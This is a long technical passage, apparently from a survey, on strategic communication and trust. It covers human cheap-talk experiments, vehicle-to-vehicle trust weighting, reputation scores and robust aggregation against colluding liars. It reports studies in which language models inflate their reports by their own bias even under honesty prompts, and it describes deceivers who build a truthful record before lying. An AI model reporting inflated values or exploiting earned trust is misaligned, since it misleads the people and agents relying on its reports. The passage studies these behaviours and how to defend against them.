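| Always report 9 | 10 | Always choose 5 | 11 |
| Respond best to how receivers really behaved | 4 | Respond best to how senders really behaved | 9 |
| No clear habit | 8 | No clear habit | 6 |

Only two of the 32 players were consistently honest as senders. Much of the extra information came from people who tried to mislead but did so predictably. A simulation with this mix of habits gave a correlation of 0.39 between state and message, close to the 0.38 that these players produced. To get that match, Cai and Wang had to assume that people with no clear habit behaved like the simplest type half the time and at random otherwise. When they instead assumed a mixture of truth-telling and bias-adding, the simulated correlation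 was 0.53.

Eye tracking offers some support for both explanations. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes an experiment in which Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked where senders looked. Senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, which fits limited reasoning. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort.

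Lafky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. A sender sees whether a colour is blue or green and tells a receiver, who picks one of three actions. If the colour is green, the sender earns 10 when the receiver learns the truth and acts on it, but 30 when the receiver wrongly believes it is blue. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and the receiver should take a safe action worth 50 to each player. In another task, the same people reported private information to the experimenters, with no other player involved. If a taste for truth explained overcommunication, people who were honest with the experimenters should have been honest with receivers too, but honesty in one task barely predicted honesty in the other. Players also behaved no differently when they knew a round would count towards their opponent's pay, so concern for the opponent does not explain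 the result either.

The experimenters also paired people with the same role and had each pair discuss how to play, which showed what they expected from the other side. Most of the truthful senders were doing what was best for themselves given those expectations, though the expectations were often wrong. A sender who thinks the receiver won't believe a lie may as well tell the truth. This kind of honesty may disappear once senders learn how the receiver responds.

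### Language models report the state plus their bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the sender's role in the original model, where the state can be any number from 0 to 1. They told each language model the state to six decimal places and its bias, and asked for one short message. They used three versions of the prompt. In the neutral version, they gave both sides' payoff formulas. In the second, they told the language model to maximize its own payoff and described in words what each side wanted. In the third, they said that accurate and honest communication was important, and gave only the sender's formula. They tested five biases from 0 to 0.12, with 200 states for each combination of language model, bias and prompt.

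The researchers registered a plan for 12,000 calls to four models. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and some further conditions, for a total of 39,569 calls. They excluded one of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B, from the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

No other agent received these messages. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a statistical receiver that learned from each model's messages which state a given message usually meant. They divided the scale into 20 equal bins and calculated the fraction of the uncertainty about the state's bin that the message removed. A score of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it gives no information about it.

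| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Models' average score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 4.5 |

The models mostly reported a number close to the state plus their bias instead of using intervals. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.40, a typical message would be 0.52. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. One prompt in three stressed honesty, so nearly all the reports from those prompts must have been inflated too. The rule probably fits less well at larger biases, because the score at 0.12 would be close to 1 if every message followed it exactly.

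These reports are informative but not honest. Each one names the sender's preferred action, which is the best message to send to a receiver that believes everything. Eight of the 32 people in Cai and Wang's experiment did the same. A dislike of lying could also produce steady exaggeration. In Kartik's model, where lying carries a penalty of strength $k$, a sender with bias $b$ exaggerates by a constant $b/k$, the point at which a slightly bigger lie would add as much to the penalty as to the gain. But $b/k$ equals the bias only if $k$ is 1, so it is simpler to suppose that the models worked out the sender's preferred action and reported it.

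Exaggerating did not help the models against the fitted receiver, which had learned to correct for it. The receiver ended up close to the true state, and the sender's loss was about $b^2$.

### What changed when the models got a hint

In another condition, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has and checked whether each message named one of the correct intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did.

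The models may not have derived the equilibrium themselves, because the hint gave them the number of intervals and the formula for the boundaries is probably in their training data. In a control, the hint overstated the number by two, and no equilibrium with that many intervals exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval despite the false number in 9 to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have worked out the intervals when it had the right number, or it may produce a division for any number it is given.

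The researchers' first analysis missed this ability because their planned decoder took the first number in each message and converted it into a state with a single linear formula. This works if every message is a plain number like 0.52. After the hint, though, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in the next, and the decoder treated these as 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals and an information score of 0.170. With a separate rule for each type of message, the researchers found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

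The researchers found two other faults. Their method for counting intervals penalized each extra interval so heavily that it could never find more than two. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning, could not recover the value of a number like 0.0592, so it treated messages that revealed almost everything as noise. The researchers took the percentages for correct intervals directly from the messages' text, so those figures do not depend on any decoder. An agent that extracts numbers from a partner's free text could make the same mistakes, even if the partner is honest.

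Using intervals made the sender worse off in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as theory predicts when the receiver has already learned the sender's habit. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.12, the sender loses 0.050 with two intervals but only 0.014 if it reveals everything. The models therefore had no reason to be vague, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do not show what models would do if vagueness benefited the sender. The models also got no feedback, so they could not find out whether exaggeration worked.

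### Senders that learn from rewards

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns from feedback using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The sender keeps a payoff estimate for each pair of state and message and updates it after each attempt. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state but sometimes tries one at random. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and always chooses the average state given the message.

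When the two sides want the same thing, this sender learns to be informative even if it starts by sending uninformative messages. Calvano and colleagues proved that, with 21 possible states, any strategy it settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, provided it experiments rarely enough. In 2,000 simulated runs, it never quite became fully honest. Because some messages are random experiments, the receiver partly discounts every message and chooses an action nearer the middle of the scale. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, so a partner may exaggerate even if it has no bias.

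When the sender is biased, its strategy never stabilizes. In simulations, it uses a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, its messages almost identify the state, but their meanings keep changing. In each state, the sender gains by using the message for the next state up. Once it learns to do this, the receiver reinterprets the messages, and the process repeats. Both sides still do better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

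That result depends on Calvano and colleagues' assumption that the receiver always knows the sender's latest strategy, or at least learns faster than the sender does. A car that decoded today's messages with last month's rule would not have that advantage.

### Messages about plans in repeated games

Language-model agents also tell each other what they intend to do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play ten rounds of one of four games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; the stag hunt; Snowdrift, where each player does best to cooperate only if the other doesn't; and Harmony, where cooperating is always best. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

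Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Cooperation and average payoffs were also higher with messages in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where promises to cooperate should convey nothing.

Much of the average effect came from two models that switched actions unusually often without messages. Qwen 2.5 changed its action in every round in 91.5% of its games, and Granite 3.3 did so in 83.2%. Messages cut the switching rate by 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 and 74 for Granite 3.3, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made the agents switch more.

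Part of the effect did not depend on the content of the messages. When Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, Falcon's expected switching fell about as much as it did with the real message. In Qwen, it fell by 12.9 points with the real message and 7.4 with the unrelated text. The experiment measured whether agents repeated their actions, so a small model that exchanges messages may be easier to predict from its last move. The experiment did not measure whether agents did what they had announced, so it does not show that their promises are reliable.

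### Subtracting a known bias

A receiver that knows a model adds 0.12 to every report can subtract 0.12 and recover the state. This removes the receiver's entire loss, whereas the equilibrium would leave it with 0.035. But the correction is right only for that habit. The next table shows how a receiver that subtracts 0.12 would fare against other senders, leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1 for the habits that add a constant:

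| What the sender reports | Receiver's loss if it believes the report | Receiver's loss if it subtracts 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 0 | 0.014 |
| The state plus 0.12 | 0.014 | 0 |
| The state plus 0.24 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| The correct one of the two equilibrium intervals | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Always 1 | 0.333 | 0.228 |
| (No message) | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Here, believing a reported interval means choosing its midpoint. Subtracting the sender's bias from that midpoint is a mistake, because in equilibrium the bias makes the message less precise without exaggerating it.

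A sender that knows about the subtraction will add 0.24 instead to offset it, as Farrell and Rabin described, and a larger subtraction would only lead it to add more. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Minozzi and Woon. Two senders with private biases reported to one receiver over 24 or 32 rounds. Receivers did well by averaging the two reports, but the senders exaggerated more and more until communication broke down.

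Subtracting the bias would also have done little for people in Cai and Wang's game. Cai and Wang calculated what different receivers would have earned on average from the messages senders actually sent at a bias of 4. A receiver that believed every report would have earned 58.2 points, and one that ignored them all 71.6. A receiver that subtracted the bias, but treated a report of 9 as 7 because exaggerating senders would report 9 in several states, would have earned 71.9. The best possible response, which requires knowing how these senders actually behaved, would have earned 76.6.

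Subtracting the bias may not work any better for language models, even though their habit of adding it was so regular. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had given them the bias as an exact number, and an agent told only to get its passenger there quickly has no such number to add. The habit was also easy to change, since the hint about intervals was enough to make GPT-5.5 name a correct interval in most of its messages. A person may need many rounds to learn a new way of reporting, but an operator can change a model's prompt between messages without the receiver knowing.

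A receiver can tolerate a fairly large error in the amount it subtracts from a report. If the sender adds a constant and the receiver's estimate of it is off by $x$, the receiver loses $x^2$. Subtracting beats ignoring the message as long as $x^2<1/12$, or $x$ is below about 0.29. A receiver that assumes the sender adds 0.12 would still do better than by ignoring the message if the sender actually adds 0.40. It does much worse if the reports stop depending on the true state, as with a sender that always reports 1. To notice such a change, the receiver needs recent cases in which it later learned the true state, and it has none for a vehicle it has just met.

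## Updating on one partner's report

A car that has just met another vehicle has no record of that vehicle's past behavior, but it can still assign a probability, the trust weight $t$, to the vehicle being honest. The car can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight to give the vehicle's report, which is often much less than the quality of the vehicle's sensor would suggest.

### When the sender may be lying

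Suppose an honest sender reports "pedestrian" with probability $d$ when somebody is on the crossing (its detection rate) and with probability $f$ when nobody is (its false-alarm rate). A dishonest sender does so with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The receiver doesn't know which kind of sender it has met, so each half of the likelihood ratio becomes an average over the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{"pedestrian"}\mid H)}{P(\text{"pedestrian"}\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{td+(1-t)x}{tf+(1-t)y}$$

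At a crossing where the chance of a pedestrian is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. If the sensor has $d=0.95$ and $f=0.02$ and the car trusts the sender completely, a "pedestrian" report has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. This raises the odds to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

Let $t$ be 0.9, and let dishonest senders always report the opposite of the truth, so that $x=0$ and $y=1$. The ratio falls to 0.855/0.118, or about 7.2, and the probability of a pedestrian is only 28%. One liar in ten makes this much difference because honest senders so rarely raise false alarms. At an empty crossing, a "pedestrian" report is more than five times as likely to come from a liar as from an honest sender's mistake.

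A "clear" report lowers the probability from 5% to 0.3% with full trust, and to 0.9% with $t=0.9$. Other kinds of liar do less damage:

| What the dishonest tenth of senders report | Chance of a pedestrian after "pedestrian" | After "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| (No dishonest senders) | 71% | 0.27% |
| Always "clear" | 71% | 0.77% |
| Always "pedestrian" | 30% | 0.27% |
| Either, at random | 41% | 0.53% |
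| The opposite of the truth | 28% | 0.86% |

The last row gives each report the least weight consistent with this level of trust, so a car that knows $t$ but not how the liars behave can use it as a cautious default. When $t$ is below about 0.52, the car should ignore the report instead, because the default would treat a "pedestrian" report as evidence that the crossing is empty, and an attacker who knew this could mislead the car by telling the truth.

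If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, as assumed earlier, the car should stop when the chance of a pedestrian is above 0.99%. At this crossing it would stop without any report, so only a "clear" report can change what it does. At $t=0.9$, a "clear" report lowers the probability to just below the threshold. If $t$ is less than 0.88, the car should stop whatever the partner reports.

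### The ceiling on a report's weight

Against a sender that may report the opposite of the truth, the likelihood ratio of "pedestrian" is $td/(tf+1-t)$. The numerator is at most $t$ and the denominator is at least $1-t$, so

$$\frac{td}{tf+1-t}\le\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At $t=0.9$, a "pedestrian" report can multiply the odds by at most 9, and a "clear" report can divide them by at most 9, however good the sensor. A perfect sensor would raise the probability after a "pedestrian" report from 28% to 32%. Raising $t$ to 0.99 with the original sensor would raise it to 62%.

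Repeating the report can't raise the likelihood ratio above $t/(1-t)$. If an honest sender's errors are independent from one message to the next, the likelihood ratio of $n$ "pedestrian" reports is $td^n/(tf^n+1-t)$. Repetition rules out a chance sensor error, but a liar would also repeat the report. Two reports bring the probability of a pedestrian to 30%, and later ones don't raise it further.

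This caution can be dangerous. At the quiet crossing in the first section, where a pedestrian is present one time in a thousand, a warning from a sender with $t=0.9$ and a perfect sensor raises the odds of a pedestrian only to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.89%. That is below the threshold for stopping, so the car would drive on despite a warning from a partner that is probably honest. If the car has reason to think that liars want it to crash rather than stop, it should use the "always clear" row instead, because then only honest senders give warnings.

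A report also changes the trust weight, which is the car's probability that the sender is honest. A report of "pedestrian" lowers it from 90% to 39%, because an honest sender rarely has a pedestrian to report, while a sender that reports the opposite of the truth sends this message 95% of the time. A report of "clear" raises it from 90% to 99.4%. The car should use the new value for later reports on other scenes. It must not use it to reinterpret the same report, because the 28% already accounts for the chance that the sender is dishonest.

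### Learning how far to trust a sender

If the car later finds out whether each report was true, it can estimate $t$ from the sender's record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for online traders that carries over easily. Suppose a sender behaves well a fixed but unknown fraction $p$ of the time, and that at first every value of $p$ is equally likely. After $r$ good reports and $s$ bad ones, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. This is a beta distribution, and its mean is

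$$t=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Seven good reports and one bad one give a score of 0.8. The spread of the distribution reflects how much evidence the score is based on, but only the mean matters for judging a single report, because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in $t$.

In odds form, the score is $(r+1)/(s+1)$, which is also the ceiling on the sender's next report. A sender with no record has a ceiling of 1, so the car ignores its report. Each confirmed good report by a sender with a clean record raises its ceiling by 1. At the crossing with a 5% chance of a pedestrian, the car should have seven good reports from such a sender before it relies on a "clear" to drive on. A car that knows nine vehicles in ten are honest could start with 9 good marks and 1 bad one instead of the two 1s in the formula.

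The score mixes honesty with accuracy, since an honest sender whose sensor misses a pedestrian also scores badly. If the car uses the score as $t$ and then applies the sensor's error rates as well, it counts the sensor's mistakes twice. The car can avoid this by giving a smaller penalty to errors that an honest sender's sensor would often make.

What counts as one report also matters. Vehicles send about ten messages a second, so if the car gave a mark for each one, a stranger could earn seven good marks in under a second by reporting the same empty road. Jøsang and Ismail's method assumes that pieces of feedback are independent, which these would not be. They also suggest giving feedback more weight when more was at stake. If a routine report earned a tenth of a mark, the sender would need 64 of them instead of seven.

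The car can also use ratings from others, discounting each by how much it trusts the rater. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, one good rating counts as half a good rating if it comes from a rater whose own record is three good ratings and no bad ones, and it counts for nothing if the rater has no record.

### Forgetting old evidence

An attacker may take over a vehicle that has been honest for years, or a software update may change how it reports. ElSalamouny (2009) points out that the beta model assumes a sender's behaviour follows the same probabilities at all times. To allow for change, the receiver usually gives old evidence less weight by multiplying $r$ and $s$ by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new mark.

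Suppose a sender makes 25 honest reports and then starts sending false "clear" reports at the 5% crossing, and the car discovers each lie afterwards. Without forgetting, the score falls from 0.963 to 0.929 after the first lie and to 0.897 after the second. Both scores are above the car's threshold of 0.88, so it would believe three lies. With $\lambda=0.9$, the score starts at 0.911 and falls to 0.824 after the first lie, so the car would reject the second. But the score also recovers faster, and nine honest reports would bring it back above 0.88.

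Forgetting also limits how much trust a sender can earn. With a perfect record, $r$ approaches but never exceeds $1/(1-\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.9$ that limit is 10, which keeps the score below 0.917. For $\lambda=0.8$ it is 5, which keeps the score below 0.857. With the lower factor, a partner's report of "clear" would never be enough for a car to drive on at this crossing. This would protect the car from false reports there but also prevent it from using honest ones.

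### Building credit in order to lie

Neither version of the score prevents the first lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. A sender becomes credible by being reliably accurate, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend until it gains more by using that reputation to deceive. Jøsang and Ismail give an example from eBay, where three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by rating each other and by making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

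*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested how well this tactic works on people. A sender and a receiver played 20 rounds together. In each round, the sender saw whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent a message. The receiver then tried to choose a number as close as possible to the true state, and afterwards learned what it was. In the basic version, the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong.

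About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. In equilibrium only about 14% would do so, because receivers would expect the trick. Across several versions of the game, senders used the tactic roughly a quarter of the time, and it earned more than the other strategies people tried. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie showed no special caution in the key round.

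Ettinger and Jehiel can account for much of this behaviour by assuming that three quarters of players reason coarsely. Receivers knew that human senders lied half of the time on average. A coarse receiver takes this to mean half of the time in every round, so it thinks a human has only a 1 in 16 chance of sending four true messages in a row. After four true messages, its probability that the sender is the honest computer rises from 20% to

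$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8/16}=80\%$$

The coarse receiver therefore puts the probability of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%. But with 28% of the human senders using the tactic, deceivers made up about 22% of all senders, slightly more than the honest computers. The coarse receiver makes the same mistake as someone relying on the beta score, which counts each honest report as a sample of how the sender will behave when more is at stake.

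An attacker on the road has an easier task than these senders, who lost points each time they told the truth in an ordinary round, because an attacker loses nothing by truthfully reporting that an empty crossing is empty. Weighting marks by what is at stake makes credit slower to build, and a low enough cap on the score can stop a sender from ever earning enough credit to exploit. A cap that depends on the decision would be more useful than a fixed one. For example, the car could accept "slow traffic ahead" from a partner with a good record but never skip a stop solely because that partner reported "clear".

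### Track records among language models

Language-model agents often have to decide which of several other agents' answers to believe. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether they use their peers' track records to do this. They trained small models with two peers, one of which had been right on five earlier questions and the other wrong, then swapped the peers' reliability at test time. A model that relied on the records should have done much worse after the swap. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning on maths problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had been judging that reasoning. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy dropped to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached after training to work alone.

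Their remedy has two steps. The model first sees only the earlier questions and the peers' answers, and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. The records don't mark which answers were correct, so the model must work that out for itself. It then gets the new question, the peers' new answers and its own summary. Because it writes the summary before seeing the new answers, a persuasive argument in them can't affect its assessment of the peer who makes it.

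In the hardest test, all four peers were copies of one language model. One argued for the right answer, and the other three argued for wrong answers with small errors in their reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 90 general-knowledge and reasoning questions when the model saw only the peers' final answers. The last column covers cases where the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer.

| Language model | Alone | With peers' answers but no records | With a summary of the records | With a summary, but the trusted peer is wrong |
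|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

Each question is worth 1.1 percentage points, so GPT-5-mini's gain from the records amounts to one question. The changes for the other two models are much too large to be due to chance. Both learned to identify the reliable peer, and both then did far worse than they would have alone when that peer was wrong. The records neither helped GPT-5-mini much nor hurt it much when they were misleading, perhaps because it still checked the answers itself.

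Gemini 3 Flash gave the peer's record too much weight. Five correct answers out of five give a beta score of 6/7, or 86%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. A receiver that used this score would have trusted the peer roughly as much as itself and examined the question more closely when they disagreed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or be taken over by an attacker.

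### Training a sender to report its confidence

A track record gives one score for all of a sender's reports, but a sender often knows that some of its answers are shakier than others. Fan and colleagues call their method for training language models to pass on this information MASCAL. After answering, the sender writes a short analysis of what could be wrong. It then chooses between two reserved words, one for high confidence and one for low. The system computes the confidence $c$ from the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ that the model gives these words:

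$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

The training reward for the analysis is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $c$ is the sender's confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. This quadratic scoring rule, from the section on cheap talk, rewards an honest probability. A second training signal adjusts $c$ directly. On one set of questions that require several searches, the average squared gap between the sender's confidence and the outcome was 0.097, compared with 0.158 for a sender trained only to answer correctly.

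The receiver needs training too. The researchers froze the sender and trained the receiver on the sender's actual reports, including the wrong ones. They hid the confidence score to find which points in the receiver's output depended on it, and gave those points more weight in training.

In the main test, one agent answered the first part of a question and a second agent finished it. Without a confidence score from the first agent, the trained pair got 47.5% of questions right, fewer than the 50.5% for a single trained agent. With the score, the pair got 59.0%. The second agent ran more searches of its own when the first agent's confidence was low. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the researchers hid the score from the finished system, and to 49.3% when they replaced it with a random number.

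When the second agent reviewed a complete solution to a maths problem, random confidence scores did more harm than missing ones. Hiding the score cut accuracy only from 78.7% to 77.4%, because the reviewer could still check the working, while random scores cut it to 73.1%. Fan and colleagues also found that a system trained without their direct calibration signal could do worse than one that sent no confidence scores. But they removed that signal from the receiver's training and left the sender unchanged, so the random-score result is better evidence that bad scores mislead the receiver.

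All the agents in these experiments started from the same base model, and the senders' training rewarded accuracy, so none had a reason to deceive. A dishonest sender could easily exploit a receiver that has learned to skip its own search when it sees a confidence score of 0.95, so the receiver would need a trust weight for the sender as well as a confidence score for the answer.

### Evidence that both agents already have

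A partner's reported probability reflects everything the partner knows, some of which the receiver may already know. An agent that doesn't notice this overlap will count the same evidence twice. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, the strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash. The two Gemini models they tested gained little from its answers, and the researchers guess that this was because they already shared its knowledge.

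Suppose the car and its partner both start from a 5% chance of a pedestrian, and both receive a roadside camera detection with a likelihood ratio of 4. Their shared odds are then 4 to 19. The car's own scanner picks up a faint return with a ratio of 2, which brings the car's odds to 8 to 19. The partner has a better view, and its own evidence has a ratio of 10, so its odds are 40 to 19 and it reports a probability of 68%.

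The correct answer uses each piece of evidence once. If $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the two agents' odds and $O_0$ is the odds from what they share, the combined odds are

$$O=\frac{O_1O_2}{O_0}$$

This holds when the evidence they do not share is independent once the true state is known. Dividing by too little gives quite different results:

| How the car forms its estimate | Chance of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
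| Ignores the partner | 30% |
| Multiplies the two odds and divides out nothing | 47% |
| Divides out only the 5% starting point | 94% |
| Divides out the starting point and the camera | 81% |

The second row is too low because it counts the rarity of pedestrians twice. The third is too high because it counts the camera twice.

The error grows if the agents keep exchanging probabilities. Suppose the car correctly reaches 81% and sends this number back. If the partner divides out only the starting point, its estimate jumps to 99.4%, although neither vehicle has seen anything new. Two agents can avoid this by sending only the likelihood ratio of their new evidence, or by remembering the estimate they last agreed on and dividing it out. Both methods can fail once a third agent joins, because the same evidence may return through another agent without a label showing where it came from.

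### When the overlap is unknown

Covariance intersection is a way to combine two estimates without knowing how much evidence they share. Suppose the car and its partner estimate a pedestrian's position along a line as $a$ and $b$, with error variances $A$ and $B$. If the errors were independent, the car could add the precisions, $1/A+1/B$. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of them, with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

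$$\frac1C=\frac{\omega}{A}+\frac{1-\omega}{B},\qquad c=C\left(\frac{\omega a}{A}+\frac{(1-\omega)b}{B}\right)$$

The combined estimate is $c$, and $C$ is the variance that the car assigns to it. If $K$ is the unknown covariance between the two errors, the true variance of $c$ is

$$C^2\left(\frac{\omega^2}{A}+\frac{(1-\omega)^2}{B}+\frac{2\omega(1-\omega)K}{AB}\right)$$

A covariance can't exceed $\sqrt{AB}$, so $2K/(AB)$ is at most $2/\sqrt{AB}$, which is at most $1/A+1/B$. Substituting this bound reduces the expression to $C^2(\omega/A+(1-\omega)/B)$, which equals $C$. The car therefore never overestimates its precision, whatever the overlap.

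In one dimension, the best choice of $\omega$ keeps the more precise of the two estimates. The method is more useful in two dimensions. Suppose the car knows the pedestrian's position to within 0.2 metres across the road but only 1 metre along it, and the partner, coming from the side, knows it to within 1 metre across and 0.2 metres along. With $\omega=1/2$, covariance intersection gives an error of 0.28 metres in both directions. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.20 metres, which is too low if both vehicles have used the same faulty map.

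The equivalent for probabilities is to combine the odds as $O_1^{\omega}O_2^{1-\omega}$. In the camera example with $\omega=1/2$, this counts the shared odds of 4 to 19 once, but it reduces the private ratios of 2 and 10 to their square roots. The result is 48% instead of the correct 81%.

Such an estimate avoids false confidence, but it can still lead to a dangerous decision. Suppose that at the quiet crossing, where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the car and its partner have independent evidence with likelihood ratios of 6 and 8. Their separate probabilities are 0.6% and 0.8%, both below the threshold for stopping. Combining the evidence correctly gives 4.6%, so the car should stop, but the cautious rule gives 0.7%, so it drives on.

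Covariance intersection also relies on each sender stating its own variance honestly. If a partner claims to know the pedestrian's position to within a centimetre in every direction, the $\omega$ that minimizes $C$ gives the car's own measurement no weight. The car has to allow for the chance that the partner is lying before it combines the two estimates.

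## Combining reports when some partners may lie

A car that hears from several vehicles could estimate how much to trust each one and weight its evidence accordingly when combining the reports. But it has no records on strangers, and liars may coordinate. It may have to assume only that at most $k$ of the $n$ senders are lying, without knowing which ones.

### Dropping the highest and lowest reports

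Suppose five vehicles report the probability of a pedestrian to a car as 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The average is 0.36, and the last report alone accounts for more than half of it. If the car believes that at most one vehicle is lying, it can use a trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest reports and averaging the other three, which gives 0.23.

Trimming limits a liar's influence without the car having to identify the liar. Suppose at most $k$ partners lie, and the car drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports. If a liar's remaining report were higher than every honest one, the $k$ reports dropped from the top would also have come from liars, making $k+1$ liars in total. The same argument applies to low reports, so every remaining report falls within the range of the honest ones. If the first four vehicles in the example are honest, the fifth can move the trimmed mean only between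 0.17 and 0.23, but it can move the plain average between 0.16 and 0.36. The car needs at least $2k+1$ reports for any to remain after trimming.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) proves that for yes-or-no reports no rule does better in the worst case. In its setting, all honest vehicles have the same detection and false-alarm rates, but the car doesn't know how their errors are correlated. The liars know the truth, see the honest reports and collude. The car counts the "pedestrian" reports and turns the count $x$ into a forecast between 0 and 1. Its absolute loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth, where the truth is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. Its regret is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they are correlated. The aim is to minimize the largest regret that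 any correlation and lying strategy could produce.

With yes-or-no reports, the trimmed mean is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le k\\[2pt] \dfrac{x-k}{n-2k} & k<x<n-k\\[2pt] 1 & x\ge n-k\end{cases}$$

If $e$ is the chance that one honest report is wrong and $\gamma=k/n$ is the share of liars, Guo and Kong's formula for the worst-case regret simplifies to $e(1-\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)$. Adding vehicles doesn't reduce this regret if the share of liars stays the same, because the worst case covers every possible correlation among the honest errors.

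Take the crossing from the previous section, with a 5% chance of a pedestrian and sensors that detect 95% of pedestrians and raise false alarms 2% of the time. An honest report is wrong 2.15% of the time. For ten vehicles, the worst cases are:

| Vehicles lying | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.038 |

A car that ignored all reports and always forecast an empty crossing would have a regret of 0.05, so a single liar in ten makes plain averaging worse than not listening. With these sensors, the theorem holds as long as at most about 36% of the vehicles are lying. When the share of liars is too large, the best rule is to ignore the reports and always make the same forecast. The car also has to know $k$, and the worst-case regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in its value of $k$. If one attacker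 can pose as three vehicles, all three count toward $k$.

The theorem doesn't cover the five probabilities in the opening example, which only illustrate the rule. Also, under absolute loss a missed pedestrian and a needless stop are equally bad, whereas so far the missed pedestrian has counted as 100 times worse.

Squared loss, which rewards well-calibrated probabilities, leads to a similar rule with less extreme forecasts. The forecast is again constant up to $k$ warnings, then rises in a straight line until $n-k$ warnings and stays constant after that. With ten vehicles, one possible liar and the sensors above, Guo and Kong's formula gives a forecast of 0.3% for zero or one warning, 8.9% for two and 69% for nine or ten. If the threshold for stopping were about 1%, the car would drive on after one warning and stop after two.

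To calculate these values, the car must know how common pedestrians are and how often the sensors err. If it knows only how common pedestrians are, ignoring the reports and forecasting that base rate minimizes its worst-case regret. If it knows neither, forecasting 1/2 does, and both results hold even if nobody lies.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of pictures and asked whether a picture belonged to a given class. They then added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Plain averaging quickly got worse as the number of adversaries grew, while the squared-loss rule did best. Majority vote did almost as well, because most of the honest classifiers were usually right. When there were only a few adversaries and they answered at random, plain averaging beat the squared-loss rule, which guards against more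 harmful adversaries.

### The only witness

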